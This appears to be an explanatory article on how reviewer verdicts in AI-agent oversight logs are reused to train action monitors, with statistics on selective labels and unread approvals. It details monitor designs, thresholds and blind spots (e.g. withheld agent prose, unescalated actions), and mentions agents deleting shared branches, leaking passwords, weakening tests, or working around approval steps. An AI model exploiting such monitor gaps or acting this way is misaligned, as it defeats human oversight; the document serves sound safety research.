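# Selective labels and rubber-stamping in oversight logs used to train AI monitors

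## How reviewers' decisions become training data

An oversight log records what AI agents tried to do, how an automated monitor scored each attempt, and what people decided about the attempts the monitor passed to them. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools one after another, sometimes unattended for hours. No company can have a person examine every step, so developers put a second model, the monitor, between the agent and its tools, and people review only a few of the steps. These reviewers' decisions may be the only human judgements of the agent's behaviour, so developers have an obvious reason to reuse them when they build the next monitor.

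### The oversight cycle

An action is a single tool call, such as a shell command or an edit to a file. The agent writes the call as text, and the software around the agent can hold it back before executing it. The text alone often does not show whether the call will do harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes an incident in which a user asked the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern that matched some of them, and issued a command to delete those. The command was well formed, and a different user might have wanted exactly that, but this one may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

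A monitor scores each proposed action and decides whether to allow it, block it or send it to a person. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) presents one such model and calls these options execute, refuse and ask. Its developers trained an existing model further on examples paired with the right answer, a standard method called supervised fine-tuning. They report that the hard part was getting right answers that match the decisions a monitor faces in use.

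A simple monitor takes little work to build. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, wrote one as a side project. It sent each pending action to a small model, which approved the routine ones (about 90%) and posted anything sensitive to Slack for a person to review.

The monitor scores an action and, if the score crosses a threshold, escalates it to a human reviewer before it runs. The reviewer, who may be the agent's own user or a specialist, approves or denies the action. The software logs the action, the score and the verdict, and adds the outcome if anyone later learns what the action did. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends also logging the monitor's configuration at the time, because a recalibrated monitor can look the same from outside but send reviewers different cases. Developers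 then use the log to change the monitor, and the new monitor selects the next batch of cases for review. The reviewer therefore has two roles, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces to separate traditions. Authorising consequential actions comes from work on autonomous weapons, and supplying data for further training comes from machine learning.

Developers can change a monitor by retuning it or by retraining it. Retuning changes the threshold, written instructions or lists of rules, but not the model's weights. *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health* (2026) gives an example from mental health coaching. Clinicians read conversations selected by automated scores and found that the safety system was unnecessarily sending users with panic-like symptoms to crisis services. Findings like this led to new risk thresholds, prompts and evaluator settings. *Persona Guardrail*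 (2026) describes a similar process, in which developers or security analysts review misclassified interactions and revise the lists of what an agent may and may not do. It treats their feedback as "a high-confidence signal".

Retraining fits the weights to past verdicts. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) built a coding agent that does this after every decision its developer makes. A small classifier scores each proposed action from 13 features, including the size of the edit, how much else it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. The classifier is a logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a probability *p* between 0 and 1. If *p* stands for the probability of approval, the textbook update after a verdict *y* (1 for approve, 0 for deny) adds η(*y* − *p*)*x* to the weights,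 where *x* is the list of features and η is a small step size. An approval therefore changes the weights a lot when *p* was low and hardly at all when *p* was close to 1. Actions with high scores run silently, those in a middle band run with a line in the summary, and only those with low scores interrupt the developer.

Past verdicts changed what the agent asked people to review. Shukla and colleagues loaded the agent with 20 invented decisions, replayed three times, from either a cautious or a permissive developer, and ran the same two tasks. Of 11 write operations, the agent stopped to ask about 6 after the cautious history and 4 after the permissive one. An approval rate of 90% or more also switched on a stored preference for fewer check-ins. The trial was tiny and the histories were synthetic, so it shows that past verdicts can have this effect but not much about how large the effect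 is in practice. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) explored using a user's earlier decisions, along with those of similar users, to predict whether that user would let an agent have a piece of data.

### Measuring a monitor

Recall is the share of harmful actions that a monitor blocks or escalates. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or escalates. The base rate is the share of all actions that are harmful, which depends on the agents and their work, not on the monitor. Lowering the monitor's threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so neither is very informative without the other.

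These measures often go by other names. Anthropic reports a false-negative rate, which is one minus recall. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "miss rate" for the same idea and "false-block rate" for false positives, but it counts out-of-scope actions rather than harmful ones. Its benchmark fixes, for each task, the set of objects the agent may modify, and an action is out of scope if it names any object outside that set. An out-of-scope action may do no damage, and an action within scope can still go badly wrong, so anyone comparing two monitors has to check which kind of action the figures refer to.

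### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask its user before most commands and file changes. In auto mode, a classifier model decides instead which actions to allow and which to block. Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 and announced in August that new sessions on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans would start in it (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

For the branch deletion, the software would first compare the command with the permission rules. An allow rule lets a matching command run at once, a deny rule blocks it, and an ask rule prompts the user. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, such as one that permits every Python command, because they would let almost anything bypass the classifier. If no rule applies, the software approves read-only actions and edits to files in the working directory, except in some protected locations; the user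 can inspect these edits later through version control. Deleting a branch on a shared server is neither a read-only action nor an edit to a file in the working directory, so the command goes to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. It first answers yes or no, without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. Most actions pass this stage and run. If an action is flagged, the classifier gets the same input again, with the last instruction replaced by one to reason carefully, and its second answer decides whether the action runs. The first stage flags many safe actions so that it misses few dangerous ones. The second stage clears most of those safe actions, but also a few dangerous ones that the first had flagged.

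Anthropic also limits the classifier's input. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and, according to Anthropic's November 2026 documentation, the project's standing instructions to the agent. Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose, which might contain a persuasive excuse, and normally withholds tool results, because a hostile web page could plant instructions there. As a result, the input sometimes doesn't show where a detail came from. For example, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the input doesn't show whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

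Claude Code's auto mode blocks actions often but rarely escalates them to a person. After a block, the agent receives a reason and tries to find a safer route. Claude Code goes back to asking the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total, and auto mode resumes if the user approves the pending action. In March, Claude Code ended a run that reached this limit with no user present. By November, the blocked action still did not run, but the agent kept working.

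### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit within set folders and run local commands, by default without network access. It can do anything the sandbox permits without review, but needs approval for other actions, such as a network request or an edit outside those folders.

Until April 2026, that approval came from the user. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, gave the job to a separate Codex agent that only approves or denies requests. They call each request an escalation, although it goes to a model and no person has to see it. They separated the two agents because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat an approval step as another obstacle.

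The reviewing agent has more information to work from than Anthropic's classifier does. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation says it receives the exact request and a compact transcript with user messages, tool calls and tool outputs, and it can also run read-only checks. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. If it denies the request, Codex passes the rationale to the main agent and tells it not to reach the same result by a workaround. The main agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. The turn ends after three denials in a row, or ten among the last fifty reviews in that turn. A user can override a denial, but the override covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewing agent reviews the retry too.

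Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the flow with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox. Auto-review handled the other 720, approving 713 and denying 7. Codex continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Under manual approval, users would have faced all 720 requests, so switching to a reviewing agent also removes nearly all of the human verdicts from the log.

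### What Anthropic and OpenAI do with verdicts

Both companies use verdicts mainly to test and tune their monitors. Anthropic collected 52 real cases in which its agent had overstepped, from sessions where an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards. It used these cases both to tune the classifier's first stage and to measure the classifier's recall. It measured false positives on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees.

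Much of the classifier's behaviour comes from a written prompt with slots for the trusted environment, the things to block and the exceptions, so customers can adjust it without changing the model. In its configuration guide, Anthropic tells them to review the denial log and, where a block was mistaken, add the destination to the trusted environment or write an allow rule. After several blocks, Claude Code offers to draft such entries from the project's files and recent commands.

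To evaluate Auto-review at OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues treated users' approvals as the correct answers. They measured how often it accepted requests that users had approved in a sample of internal sessions from March 2026. They used this as a measure of usability and tested safety separately on existing and synthetic cases, because ordinary traffic contains too few dangerous actions. In production, they track friction through approval and rejection rates, added delay, user overrides, and the commands that most often come up for review. None of these accounts reports that either company trained its classifier or reviewing agent on users' approvals; Hedwig is the clear example of such training.

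### A worked example

The figures in this table are invented. A company's agents take 100,000 actions, of which 200 are harmful. Half of the harmful actions are familiar, such as deleting shared files, and half are of a kind the monitor's developers had not seen before.

| Invented example | All actions | Not escalated | Escalated | Denied | Approved |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Familiar harm | 100 | 10 | 90 | 54 | 36 |
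| Unfamiliar harm | 100 | 70 | 30 | 6 | 24 |
| Harmless | 99,800 | 97,920 | 1,880 | 19 | 1,861 |
| Total | 100,000 | 98,000 | 2,000 | 79 | 1,921 |

This monitor either allows an action or escalates it. Of 100,000 actions, 200 are harmful, a base rate of 0.2%. The monitor escalates 120 of those 200, a recall of 60% overall, with 90% for familiar harm and 30% for unfamiliar harm. It also escalates 1,880 of the 99,800 harmless actions, a false-positive rate of about 1.9%.

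Even with a false-positive rate of 1.9%, most actions in the review queue are harmless. The harmful share of the queue is *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)), where *r* is recall, *f* is the false-positive rate and *b* is the base rate. Here that share is 6%. The reviewers deny 60 of the 120 harmful actions that reach them, along with 19 harmless ones. They approve 96% of the queue, close to the 97% approval rate that Anthropic reported for permission prompts in August 2026.

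The log therefore contains 79 denials and 1,921 approvals. Of the 200 harmful actions, the monitor let 80 pass and reviewers approved another 60, so 140 were never denied.

The log has selective labels because reviewers judged only the 2,000 actions that the monitor escalated, which are not a random sample, and the other 98,000 have no human verdict. Many of the approvals are also rubber stamps, because the reviewers did not examine the action closely enough to find a reason to deny it.

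## Finding which actions have no label

An action in the oversight log can lack a reviewer's verdict, a known outcome, or both. The verdict is missing when the monitor did not escalate the action. The outcome is missing when the action never ran, or ran and nobody found out what it did. Anyone training on the log has to separate these cases first, because a database may store them all as the same empty field.

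### Sorting the log

The invented example of 100,000 actions divides into three groups. The company could fill in every column of this table except the last.

| Group | Actions | Verdict | Outcome | Harmful (unknown to the company) |
| --- | ---: | --- | --- | ---: |
| Denied | 79 | Deny | None, because the action did not run | 60 |
| Approved | 1,921 | Approve | Known only if harm surfaces | 60 |
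| Not escalated | 98,000 | None | Known only if harm surfaces | 80 |

A denied action never runs, so the log has no record of whether it would have done harm. An approved action does run, and if it deletes someone's files, the owner may complain and the developers can record the harm. If nobody complains, either the action was harmless or the harm has not come to light. The same is true of an action that the monitor did not escalate, except that no reviewer looked at it.

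Real logs have more groups. A monitor that can block an action without human review, as Claude Code's can, produces actions with neither a verdict nor an outcome. Actions that a permission rule or a sandbox allows before any monitor checks them belong with the unescalated ones. Verdicts from a model, as in Codex's Auto-review, need their own field. The worst thing the software can do is record "approved" for every action that ran, because the 98,000 unreviewed actions then look the same as the 1,921 reviewed ones.

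### What a model learns from escalated actions

Let *X* be an action's features, *H* = 1 if the action would do harm when run, and *E* = 1 if the old monitor escalated it. The next monitor should estimate P(*H* = 1 | *X*), the probability of harm given the features. A model fitted to the reviewed part of the log instead estimates P(*H* = 1 | *X*, *E* = 1), the probability of harm given the features and the old monitor's escalation. The two can differ because the labels are selective, meaning that an earlier decision determines which cases have one. The term comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), which is about comparing human decisions and machine predictions. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, describe the gap as a change of question. For a monitor, the question changes from whether an action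 is harmful to whether it is harmful given that the old monitor already found it suspicious.

Reviewers make mistakes, so their verdicts are an imperfect measure of *H*. To isolate the effect of selection, suppose for the rest of this section that every verdict is right. Bayes' rule then gives the size of the gap:

P(*H* = 1 | *X*, *E* = 1) = P(*H* = 1 | *X*) × P(*E* = 1 | *X*, *H* = 1) / P(*E* = 1 | *X*)

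The fraction at the end is the monitor's escalation rate for harmful actions with these features divided by its escalation rate for all actions with these features. If we ignore features in the example, the monitor escalates 60% of harmful actions and 2% of all actions, so the fraction is 30. Multiplying the true base rate of 0.2% by 30 gives 6%, the harmful share of the review queue. A model that learned only from the queue, without features, would estimate the risk at 30 times its true value.

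If the features *X* include everything that influenced the old monitor, harmful and harmless actions with the same *X* had the same chance of escalation. The fraction is then 1 and the two probabilities are equal, at least for the kinds of action that the monitor sometimes escalated.

### When missing labels can be ignored

Under Rubin's definition, a label is missing at random if, once the recorded data are taken into account, its absence does not depend on its value. *Principled missing data methods for researchers* illustrates this with a calculus course in which students with low scores on a first test are more likely to drop out and so have no score on the final test. If dropping out depends only on the first score, the final scores are missing at random, and the scores of students who stayed can be used to estimate those of students who left with the same first score. If some students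 instead leave because they can tell they would fail the final test, whatever they scored on the first, their scores are missing not at random, and estimates based on the students who stayed would be misleading.

Escalated and unescalated actions can look identical in the log but differ in risk, usually because the decision to escalate depended on information that wasn't recorded. A user watching an agent might stop it because they remember that customers are using a server, while the log holds only the command. The old monitor might have read a whole conversation from which the log kept only a few numbers.

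The second requirement, which statisticians call positivity or overlap, is that every kind of case must have some chance of being labeled. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) needs both conditions to determine how well an algorithm would perform. It obtains only partial answers when the decision-makers saw information missing from the data.

Overlap means that every kind of case has some chance of getting a label. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this is rarely a reasonable assumption under selective labels, even when no information is missing from the records. The standard correction, inverse probability weighting, gives each labelled case a weight of 1 divided by its chance of having a label. A case with a one-in-ten chance counts ten times, for itself and for nine similar cases without labels. This method can't correct for a kind of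 case that has no chance of a label, because there are no labelled cases of that kind to weight. They give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial. If so, data on released defendants contain no outcomes for these people, and a model's predictions about them are extrapolation.

De-Arteaga and colleagues looked for this problem in 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which referrals to investigate, and the data show whether a child was later placed outside the home only for investigated referrals, so investigation closely resembles escalation. A model trained on the investigated referrals gave low risk scores to those that workers confidently set aside, so its extrapolation matched their judgment. The researchers then altered the data so that only referrals with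 a predicted chance of investigation above 90% kept their labels, and all others counted as safe. A model trained on the altered data generalised badly to the referrals set aside, and a test on labelled cases did not detect this. Missing overlap therefore does not always make a model generalise badly, but when it does, testing on labelled data may not reveal the failure.

If a fixed threshold alone decides escalation, the escalation probability is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so overlap fails for every action below. Missing at random can still hold, because the monitor is a program and developers can log everything it read. Once they do, *X* fully determines *E*, and no hidden factor can affect escalation. This is an advantage over studying human decisions, but actions below the threshold still have no labels. If risk changes smoothly with the score, verdicts on actions just above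 the threshold help estimate the risk of those just below it. They help little with actions that score near zero, where a monitor might place kinds of harm it has not encountered before.

*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows how wrong a model can be when it is fitted only to the cases whose labels are revealed. Each case in the paper's example has one feature, *x*, which is −1 for nine tenths of cases and 1 for the rest, and every case has the label 1. The model multiplies *x* by a weight between 0 and some maximum *B* and converts the result into a probability. With all the labels, the best available weight is 0, which gives every case a probability of one half. But once a model with a positive weight is in use, only cases with *x* = 1 clear the threshold and have their labels revealed. Those labels are all 1, so refitting raises the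 weight to *B*, as far as possible from the best value. If *B* is large, the new model fits the labelled data almost perfectly but gives a probability near 0 to nine tenths of all cases, even though they are positive. The model is artificially simple, and one with a constant term could fit every case, but the labelled data alone would not be enough to identify that fit.

To find the gaps in a real log, a developer can group actions by tool, target and score, and count the verdicts in each group. A new monitor's predictions will be guesses in groups that have many actions but no verdicts. If the threshold changed over time, or if users sometimes stepped in without being asked, the score is not enough to identify the gaps. De-Arteaga and colleagues fit a separate model that predicts the human decision from the features. The data record a decision for every case, so this model has no selective-labels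 problem. They use it to find the cases whose chance of a label was negligible, with the limit set at 5%.

### Bail decisions in New York

A large study of bail shows how much researchers can learn despite missing labels, and what they have to assume. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. New York law requires judges to consider only the risk that the defendant will fail to return to court. When a judge jails a defendant, nobody learns whether that person would have returned, so the outcome is known only for defendants who were released.

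*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) analysed the cases of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges had released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model only on released defendants, using their age, current charge and criminal record, and then scored a separate set of defendants that included people in jail. The model predicted that 62.6% of the riskiest 1% would miss a court date. Judges released 48.5% of this group, and 56.3% of those released missed a court date. The 56.3% figure covers only released defendants, whose outcomes are known, so it needs no assumption about what the jailed defendants would have done.

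It does not prove that the judges misjudged the risk, because they may have recognised it and still thought jail too harsh. To tell these explanations apart, Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is working that day, so judges see similar defendants within the same courthouse, month and day of the week. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9%, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. If the second group had ranked defendants by risk as the model did, it could have found all its additional detainees among the riskiest 12%, but only a third of them came from that group.

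The second group's extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Jailing the same number of additional people in order of predicted risk would have reduced them by 20.1%. This comparison is a form of what *The Selective Labels Problem* calls contraction. The additional people to jail are chosen from those whom lenient judges released, so their outcomes are known. The comparison assumes that lenient judges were no better than strict ones at spotting signs of risk that are missing from the data. As a check, the researchers trained a model on the lenient judges' releases and applied it to the people whom stricter judges released. Its predictions matched what those people did.

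Evaluating a policy that would also release people whom judges jailed requires outcomes that nobody observed. Kleinberg and colleagues filled in these outcomes using released defendants with similar recorded features, then simulated a rule that ranks everyone by predicted risk. The journal version (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) estimates that such a rule could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to appear in court.

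These figures assume that judges would follow the model in every case and that failure to appear fairly summarizes what they care about. Other categories of crime, including violent crime, also fell in the simulations. The most doubtful assumption is that jailed and released defendants who look the same in the data are equally risky, which is the missing-at-random condition again. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of judges who jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, when the data do not mention tattoos. The released young defendants, who have no such tattoos, would then make the jailed ones look safer than they are.

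So the researchers also computed a worst case, assuming that everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear in court. The simulated reduction in crime was still 58.3% as large, and the reduction in jailing 44.2% as large. The reductions remained this large because most of the gain came from jailing risky people whom judges had released, and the data contain those people's outcomes.

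A company with one monitor and one threshold has no strict and lenient judges to compare. It may be able to make a similar comparison if teams use different thresholds, or if the threshold once changed. Actions with scores between the two thresholds then have verdicts in one team or period but not in the other. The comparison works only if the agents' tasks were otherwise alike, and it gives no information about actions that score below both thresholds.

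### Lending

Lenders have the same gap in their data. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company that wanted to automate its decisions. The company had repayment records only for applicants whom its loan officers had accepted. If the model rejected someone an officer had accepted, he could check whether that borrower had defaulted. He couldn't check the applicants whom only the model would have accepted, because the company never lent to them. Lenders call guessing these missing outcomes "reject inference". The officers may also have relied on impressions that they never wrote down.

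Without further assumptions, the data give only a range. One end assumes that all the applicants whose outcomes are unknown would repay, and the other assumes that none would. As D'Amour explains, the width of the range is proportional to the share of applicants whom the officers refused and the model would accept. The same reasoning applies to the example monitor. If every verdict were correct, the log would contain 120 harmful actions among those escalated. Anywhere from none to all of the 98,000 others could be harmful, so the monitor's recall could be anywhere from 0.12% to 100%. The true figure is 60%, but the verdicts can't be used to narrow the range. A developer who thinks 0.12% is absurd is relying on other knowledge, such as how many incidents the company would have noticed.

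### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. It arises when doctors confirm a diagnosis mostly in patients whose first test was positive. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983, and Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, work through it for 500 invented patients screened for cancer:

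| Scan | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a recall (doctors say sensitivity) of 91%. But only a tenth of patients with normal scans had a biopsy. Scaling up the counts for abnormal and normal scans to include patients without a biopsy gives 67 cancers caught and 50 missed, so the recall falls to 57%. The correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy.

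In the example log, only escalated actions have verdicts. Every harmful action with a verdict was therefore escalated, so recall computed from verdicts is 100%, as it would be for any monitor, however bad. The false-positive rate is also 100%, because every harmless action with a verdict was escalated too. The correction cannot help, since its second row would be zero cancers out of zero biopsies. Only the harmful share of the queue, which is a predictive value, can still be estimated. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that predictive values like this remain unbiased if the test result alone decides who gets the confirming test, but not if doctors also act on other information about the patient.

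With only a handful of verdicts below the threshold, the correction would be possible but unreliable. In the cancer example, finding one missed cancer among the 40 biopsies instead of two raises the corrected recall from 77% to 87%, and finding none raises it to 100%. Cronin and Vickers found the same problem in a published study of a test for human papillomavirus, which found no missed cases among its 435 participants and reported 100% sensitivity after correction. A single missed case would have reduced that figure to 70%.

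Another version of the bias arises when researchers judge each group by a different standard. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a study of lung scans for pulmonary embolism, in which 57 of 131 patients with normal or near-normal scans had the definitive X-ray exam. For the other 74, the researchers relied on the absence of a later embolism. When positive results get the better reference test, both recall and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom the test clears) look too high. A company does much the same if it has people judge escalated actions but counts an unescalated action as harmless unless someone reports an incident.

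Selection can also make a model rank cases the wrong way round. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from emergency patients whom doctors had sent for cardiac catheterisation, an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which patients would need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5. Among catheterised patients, the AUC was between 0.740 and 0.770. For patients who had neither catheterisation nor a stress test, the researchers checked the scores against major cardiac events in the following 30 days, and the AUC was between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing.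 Such an event followed 12.7% of these patients' visits, so they were not a safe group.

The model learns that a normal ECG is a bad sign because its data omits information the doctors had. Some heart disease does not show on an ECG, and doctors seldom catheterise a patient with a normal ECG unless something else worries them, such as symptoms or a blood test. Patients with normal ECGs who do get catheterised are therefore unusually likely to have disease that the ECG missed.

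In a simulation by Schubert and colleagues, among patients with the most normal ECG, those with hidden disease had an 81.5% chance of being tested and those without it had a 13.5% chance, so being tested multiplied the odds of hidden disease by about six. Among patients with the most abnormal ECG, both groups had a 90% chance, so being tested did not change the odds. Even a model that was perfectly accurate for tested patients ranked untested ones worse than chance once hidden disease made up more than 35–40% of cases. Weighting by the true chance of testing, including the doctors' extra information, fixed the ranking, but weighting by the ECG alone did not.

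The hospital result is harder to interpret than the simulation, because the outcome measured in untested patients was not the one the models had learned to predict. But models trained at another hospital on types of heart attack that usually show on an ECG did well on the same untested patients, with AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model trained on unstable angina, which often doesn't show on an ECG, scored 0.310. An oversight log could produce the same reversal if the new monitor had less information than whatever decided which actions to escalate. Suppose the old monitor read the user's messages and the new one sees only commands. Ordinary-looking commands would have reached reviewers only when something in the conversation was alarming, so they would be associated with harm in the log.

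### How far the comparison with bail holds

When a judge releases a defendant, the release gets a label because court records show whether the defendant came to the hearing. An agent's action that is allowed to run gets a label only if it does harm and somebody notices the harm, traces it to the agent and reports it. In the example, 99,921 of the 100,000 actions ran, a far larger share than the 73.6% of defendants whom New York judges released, but the company might have outcomes for only a few of those actions.

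The few harmful actions that people report are not a random sample of the harm. People notice missing files, but they may not notice that an agent copied a password into a public log or weakened a test so that a faulty program passed. Incident reports therefore have selective labels too, and developers who add them to the verdicts will get more examples of conspicuous harm but hardly any of harm that is easy to miss.

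Jailing a defendant corresponds to denying an action, since in both cases the event never happens and its outcome stays unknown. An unescalated action is more like an untested patient, because the harm or disease may be there and the label is missing only because nobody looked. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) describes a case closer to jail, in which a small model decides which steps a larger one carries out. Steps that the small model rejects never run, and the choice of feedback determines which of its own mistakes the small model can ever observe. A monitor's low score, by contrast, lets the action run. If the score was wrong, someone could still find the evidence by examining what the action did, whereas no examination could show a judge what a jailed defendant would have done.

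### Counting unescalated actions as safe

The easiest way to fill in the missing labels is to mark every unescalated action safe unless an incident report shows otherwise. Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, examine the equivalent assumption using 90,732 court cases from Pennsylvania. Defendants who were denied bail almost always appeared in court, because the authorities were holding them. Training on the unaltered records means assuming that they would also have appeared if released. The researchers compared this with four other treatments, including dropping these cases and counting them all as failures to appear. The choice of treatment changed the models' predictions considerably, sometimes more than the choice of model did, but it made little difference to accuracy on cases with known outcomes. On those cases, one type of model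 scored between 10.6 and 11.5 under all five treatments, on a scale from −100 to 100. Testing on such cases therefore could not show which assumption was right.

In the running example, if no harm has surfaced, counting unescalated actions as safe adds 98,000 safe labels, of which 80 are false. Those 80 actions are 40% of all the harmful actions, even though an error rate of 0.08% would be excellent in most training data. Of the 80, 70 are of the unfamiliar kind. Reviewers saw only 30 harmful actions of that kind, so even if they judged all 30 correctly, the training data would label 70 unfamiliar harmful actions as safe and 30 as harmful.

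## Judging how much a logged approval is worth

The calculations so far assumed that every verdict is right. In the running example, though, reviewers approved 60 of the 120 harmful actions they saw, and the log records those approvals the same way as the 1,861 correct ones. A developer who wants to train on approvals needs to know how likely an approved action is to be harmless, which depends on what reviewers do before they approve it.

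### What an approval can mean

Suppose a user approves a command that deletes branches on a shared server. They may have examined the command and correctly judged it safe. They may have clicked without reading it, or read it without realising that other people's branches would be deleted too. Or they may have known the risk and wanted the branches gone anyway. All four cases produce the same log entry, even though each supports a different conclusion.

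| What happened | What a developer can infer |
| --- | --- |
| Examined and safe | The action was harmless, as far as this reviewer could tell |
| Not read | Nothing about the action |
| Not understood | Nothing in the request looked wrong to this reviewer |
| Risky but wanted | This user accepted the risk on this occasion |

Many people who supervise agents say they don't read every request carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permissions, allowing more than one answer. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, so an approved deletion is probably better evidence than an approved file read, even when both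 come from the same person.

Keeping only the approvals of careful people may not filter out unread ones, because care in one task may not carry over to another. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) asked 203 developers how often they approve seven types of agent action without close review. For at least one type, 64% did so often. The figure was 61% among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Both surveys rely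 on people's accounts of their own habits, and neither sample represents developers in general. The surveys show that unread approvals are common, but not how common they are in any particular log.

Reading a request does not help a reviewer if the request leaves out what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports and links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command without its effect on the user's files. The command `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

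In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) measured how often reviewers approve unsafe requests with and without this kind of information. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who can't see where the file came from. Eighty volunteers, divided among four versions of the approval screen, each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the exact details of the call, the user's original restriction and a log of the earlier steps approved 32.5%, and those who saw the same facts arranged around the consequence of the action approved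 24.2%.

Many of the approvals under the ordinary prompt therefore seem to have come from missing information. A reviewer who reads every word of a request can still rubber-stamp it if nothing in it could have led to a denial. More diligent reviewing would not have removed this fault from the data.

Other approvals are deliberate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people from outside the software industry supervise a scripted assistant through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who decided on every action approved these seven 40% of the time, but 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and only 21% approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Participants probably approved the call so often because they were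 glad to have it made, rather than because they read that request less carefully.

Such an approval is valid permission but a poor label for harm. 35% of these participants let an agent read their bank transactions to help with a travel budget. A monitor trained on their approvals might classify the same access as harmless for a user who would object to it.

The procedure around a request can also change the verdict. Yan asked another group to set standing rules in advance, and they mostly chose to be asked each time. They then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The comparison is not quite fair, because participants who had chosen "never" for a category saw no requests in it, which removed some likely denials. But this group approved each of the seven actions more often, so a developer who pools verdicts from different approval systems may be mixing labels of different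 quality.

### What the approval rate leaves out

When most escalated actions are harmless, a high approval rate can result from excellent review or from no review at all. In the running example, reviewers approve 96% of escalated actions. Perfect reviewers would deny all 120 harmful actions and approve the 1,880 harmless ones, a 94% approval rate. Reviewers who denied 79 actions at random would also approve 96%, but they would catch only about five of the harmful ones.

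Let *q* be the share of actions in the queue that are harmful, *m* the share of harmful escalated actions that reviewers approve (the reviewer miss rate), and *s* the share of harmless actions they approve. The approval rate is then *qm* + (1 − *q*)*s*. The log gives only this rate, which is not enough to work out *q*, *m* and *s*.

By Bayes' rule, an approval multiplies the odds that an action is harmful by *m*/*s*, so its worth depends only on *m* and *s*. If the ratio is 0, approved actions are never harmful, and if it is 1, approval carries no information. In the running example, *m* is 50% and *s* is 99%, so the ratio is about 0.51. Approval therefore lowers an escalated action's chance of being harmful from 6% to 3.1%, which is useful but far from proof that the action was safe.

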